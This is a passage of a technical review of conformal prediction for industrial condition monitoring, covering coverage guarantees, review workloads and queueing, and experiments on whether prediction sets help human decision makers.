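A box has four sides, and an error on any of them leaves part of the signal outside. The first study allowed each side an error rate of 2.5%, which kept the combined rate to at most 10%. This often makes the boxes larger than necessary. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), a larger study by the same team, also tried using the largest error among the four sides as a single score. For one detector, this lowered coverage from 96% to 92%, closer to the target, and made the boxes smaller.

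The larger study covered 3,414 images from 41 lines and three detectors, and coverage ranged from 92% to 100%. These figures, like those in the first study, include only signals that the detector found, because a margin can only enlarge an existing box. When the team required the guarantee to cover whole images, including missed signals, two of the detectors could not meet it with any margin until the team trained them further on railway images. Both studies were offline tests on video footage. A driver who saw "90% coverage" on a display could easily take it to mean that the system finds 90% of signals, which neither study shows.

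A point machine moves the rails that switch a train from one track to another. In *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning*, Ci, Di Santi and colleagues (2025) at the manufacturer Alstom trained a classifier to recognise faults, such as obstacles and friction, from the power the motor draws. They ran it on 58,407 movements of 28 machines on a metro and 13,119 movements of 17 machines on a rapid rail system. The classifier detected 178 faults on the metro and 21 on the rapid rail system, and experts confirmed all of them.

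Those results concern the classifier alone. For the prediction sets, the team chose an error rate of 5% and calibrated on half of its test data, which came from machines on a laboratory bench. That half contained roughly 110 movements from each of two machines, one of each type. The movements recorded in service had no labels, so nobody could measure coverage on them. Exchangeability is also doubtful, since one machine on a bench may not represent 28 machines in tunnels. The raw signals from the metro and the bench differed in amplitude, although they looked similar after processing.

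Ci and colleagues correctly explain that the confidence level describes many predictions, not a single one. They then make the misreading they warned against by telling maintainers that they can act with high confidence on a diagnosis of "obstacle" that has 95% confidence.

### Husqvarna's two regression cases

Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of garden and construction equipment, tried conformal intervals on two of its own problems. Uddin and Löfström (2023) describe both cases as experimental in *Applications of Conformal Regression on Real-world Industrial Use Cases*, and neither set of intervals was in routine use.

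The first problem was to predict how many shipping containers a route from Asia would need each week, so that staff could order them at least four weeks ahead. Demand rose in summer and had been trending upwards since 2021, so past weeks were not exchangeable with future ones. The researchers used a time-series method that does not require exchangeability. Intervals with a target of 99% covered only 80% of the test weeks. Updating the intervals after each week's result raised coverage to 90% but made them wider. The test set was small, with 51 cases in one of the analyses, but a shortfall of 9 to 19 points is too large for the random choice of calibration data alone to explain.

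The second problem was to predict the weight of a plastic chassis for a robotic lawnmower from 15 measurements of the moulding process, such as temperature and pressure. The data covered 3,438 moulding cycles, of which 516 formed the test set. All the methods Uddin and Löfström tried reached valid coverage. However, the weight may vary by at most 0.29%, and they could not tell without further experiments at the factory whether the intervals were narrow enough to meet that standard.

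### Covering several components at once

An operator of a machine with several components may need every diagnosis to be right at the same time. If each of four components has a 95% prediction set and the misses are independent, all four sets contain the true diagnosis only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

Bùi tested this in *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems*, an offline study of public data from a laboratory rig. The rig's cooler and pump each have three possible conditions, and its valve and accumulator each have four, which makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 144 states. The data include ten stable one-minute cycles for every state.

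To cover all the components jointly, Bùi treated each block of ten cycles as one case. The score of a block is the worst of its 40 true-label scores, one for each component in each cycle. The rank proof works as before, with blocks in place of parts. With 43 calibration blocks and a target of 95%, q is the second largest of the 43 scores. Bùi repeated the procedure on 30 random splits of the data, with two kinds of classifier.

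| Average result at a 95% target | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets: all four components covered in a cycle | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Separate sets: all four covered in all ten cycles | 49.9% | 54.6% |
| Joint sets: all four covered in all ten cycles | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| Separate sets: states left open, out of 144 | 3.75 | 2.48 |
| Joint sets: states left open, out of 144 | 103.9 | 13.7 |

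Joint calibration brought coverage close to the target for both classifiers, but their set sizes were very different. With logistic regression, the sets contained all 144 states in at least half of the splits, so the operator would have learned nothing from them. The random forest's sets averaged six states or fewer in half of the splits, but a few splits with extreme calibration scores raised its overall mean to 13.7. This happened because there were only 43 calibration blocks, so one or two unusual blocks could enlarge every set.

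The separate sets are smaller, partly because some of them are empty. An empty set, which excludes every possible state of the system, occurred in 8.1% of cycles with logistic regression and 9.8% with the random forest. Bùi advises that software should have an explicit response to an empty set, such as escalating the case to a person.

The study also applied the joint sets to cycles in which the rig might not yet have settled into a steady state. Calibration had used only stable cycles, so exchangeability no longer held. With the random forest, coverage of whole blocks fell from 0.946 to 0.830. With logistic regression it fell only to 0.942, but mainly because the sets contained nearly every state and so rarely excluded the true one.

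This matters for any machine that starts up, warms up or changes speed. Some methods can adjust the calibration to a changed process, but they rely on additional assumptions. Bùi suggests simpler fallbacks: withholding a diagnosis for now, waiting for more cycles, or sending the case to a human diagnostician.

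## How a coverage level turns into a review workload

A plant that uses prediction sets needs a rule for acting on them. A common rule is to accept the label automatically when the set contains only one, and to send the part to an operator when the set contains several labels or none. The plant's choice of coverage level does not alone determine how many parts the operator will have to review.

### The same coverage with four times the reviews

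Suppose a model has two labels, pass and fail, and the plant compares two ways of building its prediction sets. Both have 95% coverage, and neither produces empty sets.

| Per shift of 2,000 parts | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Singletons, accepted automatically | 1,800 (90%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Sets with both labels, escalated | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong singletons | 100 | 100 |
| Error among accepted parts | 5.6% | 8.3% |

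With 95% coverage, 100 of the 2,000 sets miss the true label. A set with both labels cannot miss, so all 100 misses are singletons, which the line accepts. Rule B has the same number of misses among fewer accepted parts. Under either rule, the error rate among accepted parts is above the 5% that an operator might expect from 95% coverage.

An empty set always misses, so for two labels the general formula is

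error among singletons = (share of sets that miss − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

With more than two labels, sets containing several labels can also leave out the true one, so the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove a formula for the error rate with two labels and point out that earlier papers used several different formulas, none of them correct for the setting of the 2025 paper. A plant that calibrates once and keeps the same threshold also has to allow for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance, so its guarantee needs two numbers, a limit on the error rate and the probability that the limit holds.

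### Counting set types against true labels

Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, proposes measuring the workload directly. After calibration, the plant freezes the thresholds and runs the model on a separate group of labelled parts, the audit split. It then counts how often each type of set occurs with each true label. Here is an invented audit of 2,000 parts:

| Prediction set | Actually good | Actually defective | Total |
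|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 1,500 | 8 | 1,508 |
| fail | 60 | 62 | 122 |
| pass, fail | 340 | 30 | 370 |
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rate the plant needs is a sum of cells divided by 2,000:

- The commitment rate, the share of singletons, is (1,508 + 122)/2,000 = 81.5%.
- The deferral rate, the share of all other sets, is 370/2,000 = 18.5%.
- The wrong-singleton rate is (8 + 60)/2,000 = 3.4%, which makes the error among singletons 68/1,630 = 4.2%.

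The rows also show whether the action for each type of set makes sense. Only 8 of the 1,508 "pass" singletons are defective, but 60 of the 122 "fail" singletons are good. The earlier costs were 50 for passing a bad part, 5 for scrapping a good one and 2 for a review by a perfect reviewer. Accepting a "pass" singleton without review therefore costs 0.27 on average, which is less than a review. Scrapping a "fail" singleton without review costs 2.46, slightly more than a review. A two-label set costs 4.05 if the line passes the part and 4.59 if it scraps it, so a review is cheaper than either. At these costs, the plant should also escalate the "fail" singletons, which raises the workload from 370 to 492 parts.

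The plant cannot use the calibration parts for this, because they set the threshold. With 99 calibration parts and a 90% target, exactly 90 of the 99 will have their true label in the set (barring ties), however good the model is. The audit parts were not used to set the threshold, so each count from them follows a binomial distribution, and the plant can compute an ordinary confidence interval for it. For the 8 defective parts that passed, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 16 per 2,000. The interval is valid only if the plant decides in advance on one rule and one rate to measure, so it does not apply if engineers try twenty settings on the same audit parts and keep the one that looks best.

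A plant with too few labels for an audit can leave out one calibration part, recompute the threshold, test that part, and repeat for each of the others. Zwart recommends this leave-one-out method only for planning because it has no strong guarantee.

Zwart also corrects for small calibration sets. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard method sets the threshold at the 91st smallest score. In simulations, coverage over the next 100 cases fell below 90% in 41% of runs. The correction uses the Beta distribution of realised coverage to find the lowest position that keeps this risk to a chosen level. For a 10% risk, that is the 95th smallest score. A higher threshold lets more labels into the sets, so more cases need review. Across twelve toxicity tests, the correction reduced the share of single-label sets from 52% to 40%, which would mean 240 more escalations per 2,000 cases.

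### Toxicity and solubility

The toxicity data come from Tox21, a public collection of laboratory tests in which a chemical is either active or inactive. Zwart reports audits for two of the tests, both with a 90% coverage target for each class and the small-sample correction.

| Audit result | SR-MMP | NR-AR |
|---|---|---|
| Active chemicals in the data | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Singletons | 77% | 16% |
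| Deferred | 23% | 84% |
| Wrong singletons, as a share of all cases | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Error among singletons | 11% | 38% |

Coverage was 92% for the first test and 94% for the second, so coverage alone would make NR-AR look slightly better. But its prediction sets would leave most cases to people and give the wrong answer in more than a third of the rest. The single label "active" was wrong about two times in three, while "inactive" was wrong only about once in a hundred.

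The solubility example illustrates the choice a plant faces between more reviews and more wrong exclusions, but its figures are imprecise. The model stays the same and only the calibration settings change. One setting defers an estimated 785 of every 1,000 molecules and wrongly rules out 3 soluble ones, while another defers 514 and wrongly rules out 12. These are leave-one-out estimates from 319 molecules, with wide intervals for deferrals (663 to 896 for the first setting and 376 to 675 for the second), and the two settings have different coverage targets. The published outcomes for the second setting add up to only 909 of 1,000, so its real deferral rate may be higher.

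Zwart's analysis covers two labels and assumes exchangeability. The same counting would work for four labels, but the table would have up to 16 types of set, and many cells would hold too few parts to be useful.

### When the reviewers cannot keep up

The cost calculation above assumes that someone is free to do the review. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, state the condition for a stable queue:

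parts per hour × share escalated < number of reviewers × reviews per hour for each.

The invented line produces 250 parts an hour, and one operator who needs a minute per part can review 60. The plant can therefore escalate less than 24% of parts. Rule A sends the operator 25 parts an hour. Rule B sends 100, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour and reaches 320 parts by the end of the shift.

Waiting times rise well before that limit. If escalations arrive at random and review times vary randomly around one minute, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 43 seconds when the line escalates 10% of parts. At 20%, the average wait is five minutes, and about 20 more parts go by in that time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the same point about language models that pass questions to busy experts: when capacity is limited, the penalty for deferring a case depends on the current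 state of the system.

The 492 reviews from the audit table come to 24.6% of parts, just over the limit, so the plant should drop the reviews that save least. Reviewing a two-label set saves 4.05 − 2 = 2.05 on average, while reviewing a "fail" singleton saves 0.46, so the "fail" singletons are the ones to drop first. A capacity limit works like a higher price for reviews, and here any price between 2.46 and 4.05 would have led to the same choice.

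Singh and colleagues instead suggest raising the allowed error rate α until the share of escalated cases fits the capacity. They did not test this, and it has two drawbacks. It lowers coverage whenever the operator is busy, so more wrong singletons go through at those times. Raising α can also stop reducing the workload. Zwart shows that with two labels whose softmax values add up to one, a rule can produce two-label sets or empty sets, but never both. As α rises, the two-label sets disappear, and then the number of empty sets grows. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) observed this on two image datasets with more labels, where the experts' workload under the simple softmax score fell at first as α rose and then climbed again.

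### A benchmark on fifteen datasets

Singh and colleagues tested the singleton rule on 15 public datasets with a rare class, such as fraud, disease or equipment failure. On each dataset, they combined seven types of model, three ways of calibrating probabilities and ten random splits, for 3,150 runs in total, all with a 90% coverage target.

With one threshold for all cases, the prediction sets contained the true label for only 30.5% of rare-class cases, and people had to review 12.5% of all cases. Using a separate threshold for each class raised rare-class coverage to 92.2% but roughly tripled the review workload, to 38.3% of all cases.

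In the most industrial dataset, 1.7% of the records are failures in the air pressure system of Scania trucks. With gradient-boosted models and a single threshold, coverage of the failures was 0.8%. Class-wise thresholds raised it to 89.8%, and the system sent 34.1% of cases to technicians, or about 20 reviews for every actual failure.

The benchmark's evidence on cost is less convincing. It assigns a cost of 10 to a missed rare case and 1 to a false alarm. At 0.5 per review, the text reports an average cost of 0.313 for the authors' preferred version of the rule and 0.510 for a probability cut-off tuned to the costs, which sends no cases to review. The summary table instead lists the tuned cut-off at 0.340 and the preferred version at 0.021, with 71.9% of cases deferred. Reviewing those cases at 0.5 each would add 0.36, so the table evidently leaves out the cost of review. Adding that cost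 to the table's figure for plain class-wise sets gives 0.33, almost no saving over the tuned cut-off's 0.340. The findings on coverage and workload do not depend on these costs.

A plant can calculate its own break-even price for a review by dividing the reduction in error costs per case by the share of cases reviewed. For the plain class-wise sets in the table, this is (0.340 − 0.143)/0.383, or about 0.51. The rule lowers total cost only if a review costs less than about half as much as a false alarm.

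### Thresholds with a guarantee on accepted cases

With the methods so far, a plant chooses a coverage and then finds out how many accepted cases are wrong. It may prefer to set a limit on those errors first and then find the threshold that accepts the most cases without exceeding that limit.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, do this for a system in which one language model answers a question, a second scores the answer, and the first can revise it. The method has four steps:

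1. List the candidate rules in advance. Each combines a minimum score with a maximum number of attempts.
2. Have experts check a fixed number of answers that the candidate rules would release.
3. For each rule, compute how likely it would be to see so few errors if its true error rate were at the limit. Approve the rule only if this probability is very small.
4. Use the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, escalate everything.

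The more rules the plant tests, the more likely a bad one is to pass by luck, so step 3 becomes stricter as the list grows. Suppose the limit is 5% and the plant accepts a 10% risk of approving a bad rule. For a single candidate, 45 accepted parts without an error are enough, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.10. With 30 candidates and the risk split equally among them, the first approval requires 112 accepted parts without an error. Cho and Sun use a more efficient version of this correction, called weighted Holm.

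In a test on questions about financial reports, with a 5% error limit, the method released an average of 2.5% of answers without review after 1,000 evaluations, because no rule passed in 27 of 30 repetitions. After 5,000 evaluations, it released 24.2%. The error rate among released answers was about 1.2% throughout. Simpler rules that waited for several high scores in a row released 77% to 87% of answers, but with error rates of 5.7% to 8.2%.

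A quarter of the work is a modest gain from 5,000 evaluations. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between a rule's true error rate and the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, a rule with a 5% error rate needed 600 evaluations to reach its automation target reliably, and one with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. A plant whose model only just meets its quality limit will therefore need far more evaluations to prove it than a plant with a better model.

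In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar procedure to the person and the model together. They choose the policy that reaches a target with the least human review on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on another. In an audit of patient records, two AI systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. The second system's confidence evidently separated its errors from its correct answers better, which the accuracy figures do not show.

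### Choosing among several reviewers

When a plant has several reviewers, the labels in the prediction set can help decide who gets the case. Bary and colleagues send it to the expert who was most accurate on past cases where both the true label and the expert's answer were in the set. A case with the set "scratch or dent" would go to an inspector who rarely confuses those two defects, even if others are more accurate overall.

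On a dataset of skin images with nine simulated experts, one of Bary and colleagues' models was 81.2% accurate on its own, and the best expert was 80.6% accurate. Together they reached 89.6%, with 39% of images going to an expert. The strongest competing method, which trains a model to decide when to defer, reached 89.2% while sending only 15% of images to an expert. It needed 8,000 labels from every expert, compared with 840 for Bary and colleagues' method. Their method therefore needs fewer labels before launch but more reviews afterwards. It can also add or remove an expert without retraining, which suits a plant with changing shifts.

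It doesn't limit how many cases each expert receives, so the inspector who is best at telling scratches from dents would get all of them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues that assigns cases under individual workload limits, using error rates estimated beforehand. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that instead learns each reviewer's abilities during operation while keeping to long-run limits.

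### How accurate the reviewers need to be

Most of these results depend on what happens after escalation. Cho and Sun treat the expert's judgement as the truth, and their guarantee covers only the answers released without review. Their case study used corrected benchmark answers in place of experts, so it provides no evidence about human errors. Bary and colleagues assume that an expert is equally accurate on all cases with the same true label, although a faint dent is harder to recognise than a deep one.

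If the reviewer is always right, rules A and B both result in 100 wrong decisions per shift. If the reviewer is wrong about 10% of escalated parts, rule A results in 120 and rule B in 180. Rule B's heavier workload could also make the reviewer less accurate, and an error rate of 15% would raise its total to 220.

Singh and colleagues include a reviewer error rate in their costs and report that deferral still saved money as long as the rate stayed below 18%. They hold the rate constant but acknowledge that fatigue could raise it over a long shift. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) present a method that allows experts to come and go and their accuracy to change over time. It learns only from the answers of whoever received the case. It still depends on feedback about whether each answer was right, which may take weeks to arrive on a production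 line.

A plant can make a first estimate of its operator's miss rate before launch, using its audit split. The operator judges the parts that the rule would escalate, at line speed and without seeing the labels. The invented audit has 370 such parts, but only 30 are defective. If the operator misses 3 of the 30, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 2% to 27%, so the plant would need many more defective parts to know whether the operator is good enough.

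## Whether people decide better with prediction sets

The workload calculations above depend on the reviewer's accuracy, which could change if the reviewer sees the model's prediction set. A set can narrow the choice to a few labels, but it can also leave out the correct one or take longer to read than it takes to inspect the part.

### Conformal sets against lists of three

The clearest evidence in favour of sets comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a preregistered trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024). Participants recognised objects in photographs taken from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, one group of 50 people had no help, another saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set. The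 researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the true label about equally often.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to choose from | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Coverage of the conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of a conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect on accuracy: conformal set against no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
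| Effect on accuracy: conformal set against three labels | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The effects are differences between group averages, divided by the typical spread among participants. All six are statistically significant. In the emotions task, an effect of 0.4 corresponded to accuracies of 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. People with conformal sets were significantly faster than the other groups only in the names task.

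In two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. In the emotion task, its top label was right 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than people with conformal sets. If accuracy were all that mattered, accepting the top label would have been the better policy.

In the emotions task, participants mostly had trouble choosing within the set. They picked a label from the set 92% of the time, but only 59% of their answers were right, so at least 33% of all answers were wrong labels from the set. Only 8% of the sets lacked the true label, so in at least about 25% of cases, participants chose a wrong label from a set that contained the right one.

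The trial had no group that saw only the model's top label. This is a serious gap because conformal sets helped most when they were singletons, and a singleton looks just like an ordinary prediction. The results are also less informative about a plant that accepts singletons automatically, because operators there see only sets with several labels or none, and the benefit was smaller for sets with several labels.

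The screen in the emotions task displayed "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the labels shown, which is the common misreading of coverage. Participants chose from the conformal sets 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying set sizes may help people judge when to trust a set. But the similar rates do not show that people rejected the sets that lacked the correct answer.

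Prediction sets can also pass a model's weaknesses on to the people who use them. The model was poor at recognising some objects, such as bandages and buckets, and people who saw its sets tended to do worse on those objects than people without help. Inspectors could likewise do worse with sets than without them on a rare defect that the model has barely learned.

### Easy and hard images

For *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) divided 600 people into four groups. Each person labelled 16 photographs using a searchable list of 1,000 labels. The first group saw no predictions, and the second saw only the top label with its softmax score. The third saw the top ten labels with their scores, and the fourth saw a conformal set with a 95% coverage target and no scores.

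Twelve of the 16 photographs had artificial blur, snow or frost, so they were not exchangeable with the calibration images. The researchers also sorted the photographs into easy and hard ones, according to how much probability the model gave to the true label. These are the estimated accuracies for hard, corrupted photographs:

| Display | Photographs with smaller sets (30 labels on average) | Photographs with larger sets (91 labels on average) |
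|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top label | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten labels | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

In the first column, people given conformal sets were nearly twice as accurate as unaided people. In the second, conformal sets made almost no difference, and the other two displays lowered accuracy by 11 and 22 points. The two columns cover different photographs, so the difference between them does not show that longer lists help.

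Conformal sets did better than the other displays mainly because they still contained the true label. They included it for 90% of the photographs in both columns, while the top ten labels included it for 60% and 20%. The 90% coverage is partly due to the choice of photographs, since Zhang and colleagues saw coverage of around 80% in other samples of corrupted images. Each column also uses only ten photographs. The statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not between individual photographs, so another ten might give a different ranking.

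For easy corrupted photographs, the order reversed. People's accuracy was 89.6% with the top label, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with conformal sets. All three displays contained the true label every time, so the extra labels only added wrong options.

Whether prediction sets are worth showing therefore depends on how many of the cases are hard. Compared with showing the top label, showing sets raised people's accuracy by an average of 19 points on hard corrupted photographs and lowered it by 10 on easy ones. Sets would raise overall accuracy only if more than about a third of the photographs were hard. The share of hard cases is probably much lower among all the parts on a production line, but it could be higher among the parts that the model escalates.

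On hard, uncorrupted photographs, people shown conformal sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets were smaller and 52.8% when they were larger. The smaller sets averaged 8 labels and the larger ones about 51, according to the paper's table of test images. (Its text gives 2.6 and 19.5, which are the averages for easy photographs.) On the photographs with smaller sets, people shown the top ten labels were right 64.5% of the time and people shown the top label 55.6%, but the uncertainty intervals overlap.

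### What people think of sets

After the experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked participants what they would pay to use the same display again. The average offers were between $1.70 and $1.84, about twice the extra $0.86 to $0.98 in bonuses that participants had earned by using the displays. Participants with conformal sets had earned the largest extra bonuses, but their average offer was not the highest.

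*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) also found that prediction sets raised people's trust in a model without a measured improvement in their accuracy. Two groups of 15 people labelled 18 small photographs, one group seeing the model's top label and the other a conformal set. People with sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, against 5.9 for those with the top label, but both groups labelled 76% of the photographs correctly. The researchers chose six of the photographs because the top label was wrong and the set contained the right one, which should have favoured the sets. With groups this small, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points in accuracy.

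High trust is a problem when the set is wrong. In a second experiment with 60 people, Babbar and colleagues included three photographs whose sets did not contain the true label. People who saw these sets picked one of the wrong labels 93% of the time. Another group, shown no sets for these photographs, labeled them more accurately. If an operator reviewing parts behaves the same way, they will rarely correct a set that omits the real defect.

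### Confining people to the set

Software can also require people to choose a label from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people who made 194,407 predictions about photographs. Some could choose only from the set, while others were encouraged to choose from it but could pick any label. Those restricted to the set were more accurate. This suggests that choosing outside the set lost the others more correct answers than it gained them.

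Under the strict rule, accuracy is the coverage multiplied by how often people choose correctly when the set contains the true label. Higher coverage makes the sets larger and the choice harder, so the highest coverage is not necessarily the best. In this invented example, 90% coverage gives the most right answers:

| Coverage | Right choice when the set contains the true label | Overall accuracy |
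|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 88% | 79% |
| 80% | 95% | 76% |

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for the best coverage level by testing several on real people. They assume that someone who picks the right label from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. Each answer is then evidence about several coverage levels, which shortens the search. The method needs feedback on whether each answer was right.

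Under the strict rule, someone who would have been right without the prediction set must be wrong if the set leaves out the true label. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and present a way to keep its frequency below a chosen limit. They use data from two human experiments to show a trade-off between limiting this harm and raising average accuracy.

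Under the strict rule, an operator who saw the crack in the part described earlier could not report it, because the part's prediction set contained only "scratch". Operators may also have information that the model lacks. People labelling photographs in an experiment rarely do, so their results probably overstate the benefit of restricting operators to the set. A plant that tries the strict rule should at least add a "none of these" option.

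### How to choose within a set

Hullman and colleagues argue that the problem lies partly in the form of the output. Unlike calibrated probabilities, a prediction set does not show which of its labels are more likely, so it is not enough to work out which choice would minimise average loss.

Suppose the prediction set for a part is "good or dent", and the operator has looked at the part, still cannot tell which it is, and must pass it or scrap it. As before, passing a dented part costs 50 and scrapping a good one costs 5. If the probability of a dent is 0.05, passing the part costs 2.5 on average and scrapping it costs 4.75, so the operator should pass it. If the probability is 0.20, passing costs 10 and scrapping costs 4, so the operator should scrap it. The set could be the same in both cases.

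The value of a prediction set depends on how well the person using it can pick out the true label. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes, an expert who picks the true label whenever the set contains it and a guesser who picks from the set at random. If the sets had 95% coverage and three labels each, the expert would be right 95% of the time and the guesser about 32%. If they had 85% coverage and one label each, both would be right 85% of the time.

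People use prediction sets in several ways. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 39% of the participants given conformal sets said they looked at the set first and then judged its labels. Another 23% said they formed their own opinion and then checked it against the set. Hullman and colleagues also cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out.

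Prediction sets can work well for ruling out a rare defect. In the earlier example of class-wise coverage, 117 of 2,000 parts had "dent" in their sets, including 18 of the 20 dented parts. Only 2 of the other 1,883 parts, or about 0.1%, were dented. The sets are much less reliable for confirming a defect, since 99 of the 117 parts were not dented.

### The case for worst-case decisions

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, published a month before Hullman and colleagues' argument, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) identified a decision maker for whom prediction sets are the right output. They agree that calibrated probabilities suit someone who minimises average loss. Their decision maker instead wants a limit on the loss from each decision that holds at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time, and wants these limits to be as low as possible on average.

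Someone who knows only the set and its coverage should then choose the action whose worst outcome, among the labels in the set, is least bad. For "good or dent", passing the part costs 50 at worst and scrapping it costs 5 at worst. The operator therefore scraps it, which limits the cost to 5 if the true label is in the set. When the probability of a dent is only 0.05, scrapping costs 2.25 more on average than passing the part.

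Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a well-designed set contains all the information this decision maker needs. The best design depends on the consequences of each decision and generally differs from the usual method, which includes every label whose score is below a threshold. The proof therefore doesn't show that ordinary conformal sets are best for a cautious operator.

The rule also protects only against labels in the set. If a dented part's set contains only "good", the operator passes it with a supposed cost limit of zero, and the plant loses 50. At a rate of 90%, the guarantee allows the cost to exceed its limit by any amount for 200 of 2,000 parts.

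Hullman and colleagues accept the result but point out that such caution suits only some uses. A plant that makes 2,000 similar decisions a shift and can absorb a few mistakes has good reason to minimise its average loss, which calls for probabilities. A railway deciding whether a train may cross a doubtful point machine has more reason to want a limit on its loss, but it would need a coverage rate far above 90%. The case for probabilities also assumes that people use them well, and the experiments on displayed confidence give reason to doubt that.

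### Showing sets selectively

If sets help with some cases and hurt with others, software could show them only where they are likely to help. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) estimate how often people would be wrong about each case with and without extra information, and show it where they expect it to reduce errors most. To make these estimates, a plant would need past decisions made both with and without sets.

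In one experiment, people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories and could see 95% conformal prediction sets for at most 6 or 14 of every 20 photographs. They were right 80% of the time when software chose when to show a set, and 77% when they chose for themselves. The limit on sets made a larger difference, with accuracy of 83% when the limit was 14 and 74% when it was 6. Since people did not choose their limit, this is good evidence that the sets helped with this task.

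The study by Giacchetta and colleagues is weaker evidence for keeping a person in the decision. They recalculated the results using the model's prediction instead of the person's answer whenever the software had shown a set. Accuracy would have been 82% rather than 80%, which was not a statistically significant difference. As in the emotions and names tasks, people with sets were no more accurate than the model.

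Another option, described in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), is to have an expert list the plausible labels first. The software then removes unlikely labels and adds any that the expert may have missed. It uses one threshold for labels on the expert's list and a stricter or looser one for the rest. Engineers set the first threshold from calibration cases where the expert's list contained the true label, and the second from cases where it did not. This gives separate guarantees for keeping correct labels and for recovering missed ones.

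The second threshold is hard to set when the experts are good. If an operator's lists contain the true label for 95% of 1,000 calibration parts, only the other 50 parts can be used to set it. Operators may also change how they write their lists once they know the software will correct the lists, which breaks exchangeability. Noorani and colleagues describe a version of the method that adjusts to such changes, but it needs the true label after every case. Their tests measure the coverage and size of the combined sets, not the decisions people make with them.

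### Evidence from trained operators

None of these experiments tested trained operators at their own work, and published trials that do are hard to find. Exact replications are also scarce. The closest is by Giacchetta and colleagues, who used the same kind of photographs as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez but had no group that worked entirely without prediction sets.

It is hard to predict how the results would carry over to an inspection line. Cresswell and colleagues made every label equally common and showed participants the right answer after each case, whereas on the line nearly every part is good and the inspector may never learn the right answer. The line also has only four labels, so a set of two narrows the choice much less than a short list drawn from 1,000. But an experienced inspector may be much better than a member of the public at choosing between "scratch" and "dent".

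A plant should therefore not assume that sets will make its reviewers more accurate. It can test this by randomly showing the set for half of the escalated parts and only the top label for the other half, then having someone else check all the parts carefully. It would need about 900 parts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. Collecting these 1,800 parts would take about five shifts at the earlier audit's rate of 370 escalations per shift, and checking them would take additional time. The trial would need more parts if a few operators made all the decisions, because the same person's judgements tend to be similar.

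## Flags for inputs unlike the training data

No prediction set can include the correct label for the cracked part described earlier, because the model has no label for cracks. An OOD flag can warn the operator about such a part, but detectors raise flags for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason.

### Three questions behind a flag

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three questions that engineers often run together. Is the input outside the approved operating conditions? Is it unlike the training data? Is the model likely to be wrong about it? On the inspection line, the answers could differ like this:

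| Part on the belt | Outside approved conditions? | Unlike the training data? | Model likely to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved part from a rarely used mould, with one deep scratch | No | Yes | No |
| An aluminium part, when the plant has approved the model only for steel but trained it on both | Yes | No | No |
| A hairline mark between "good" and "scratch", of a kind common in the training set | No | No | Yes |

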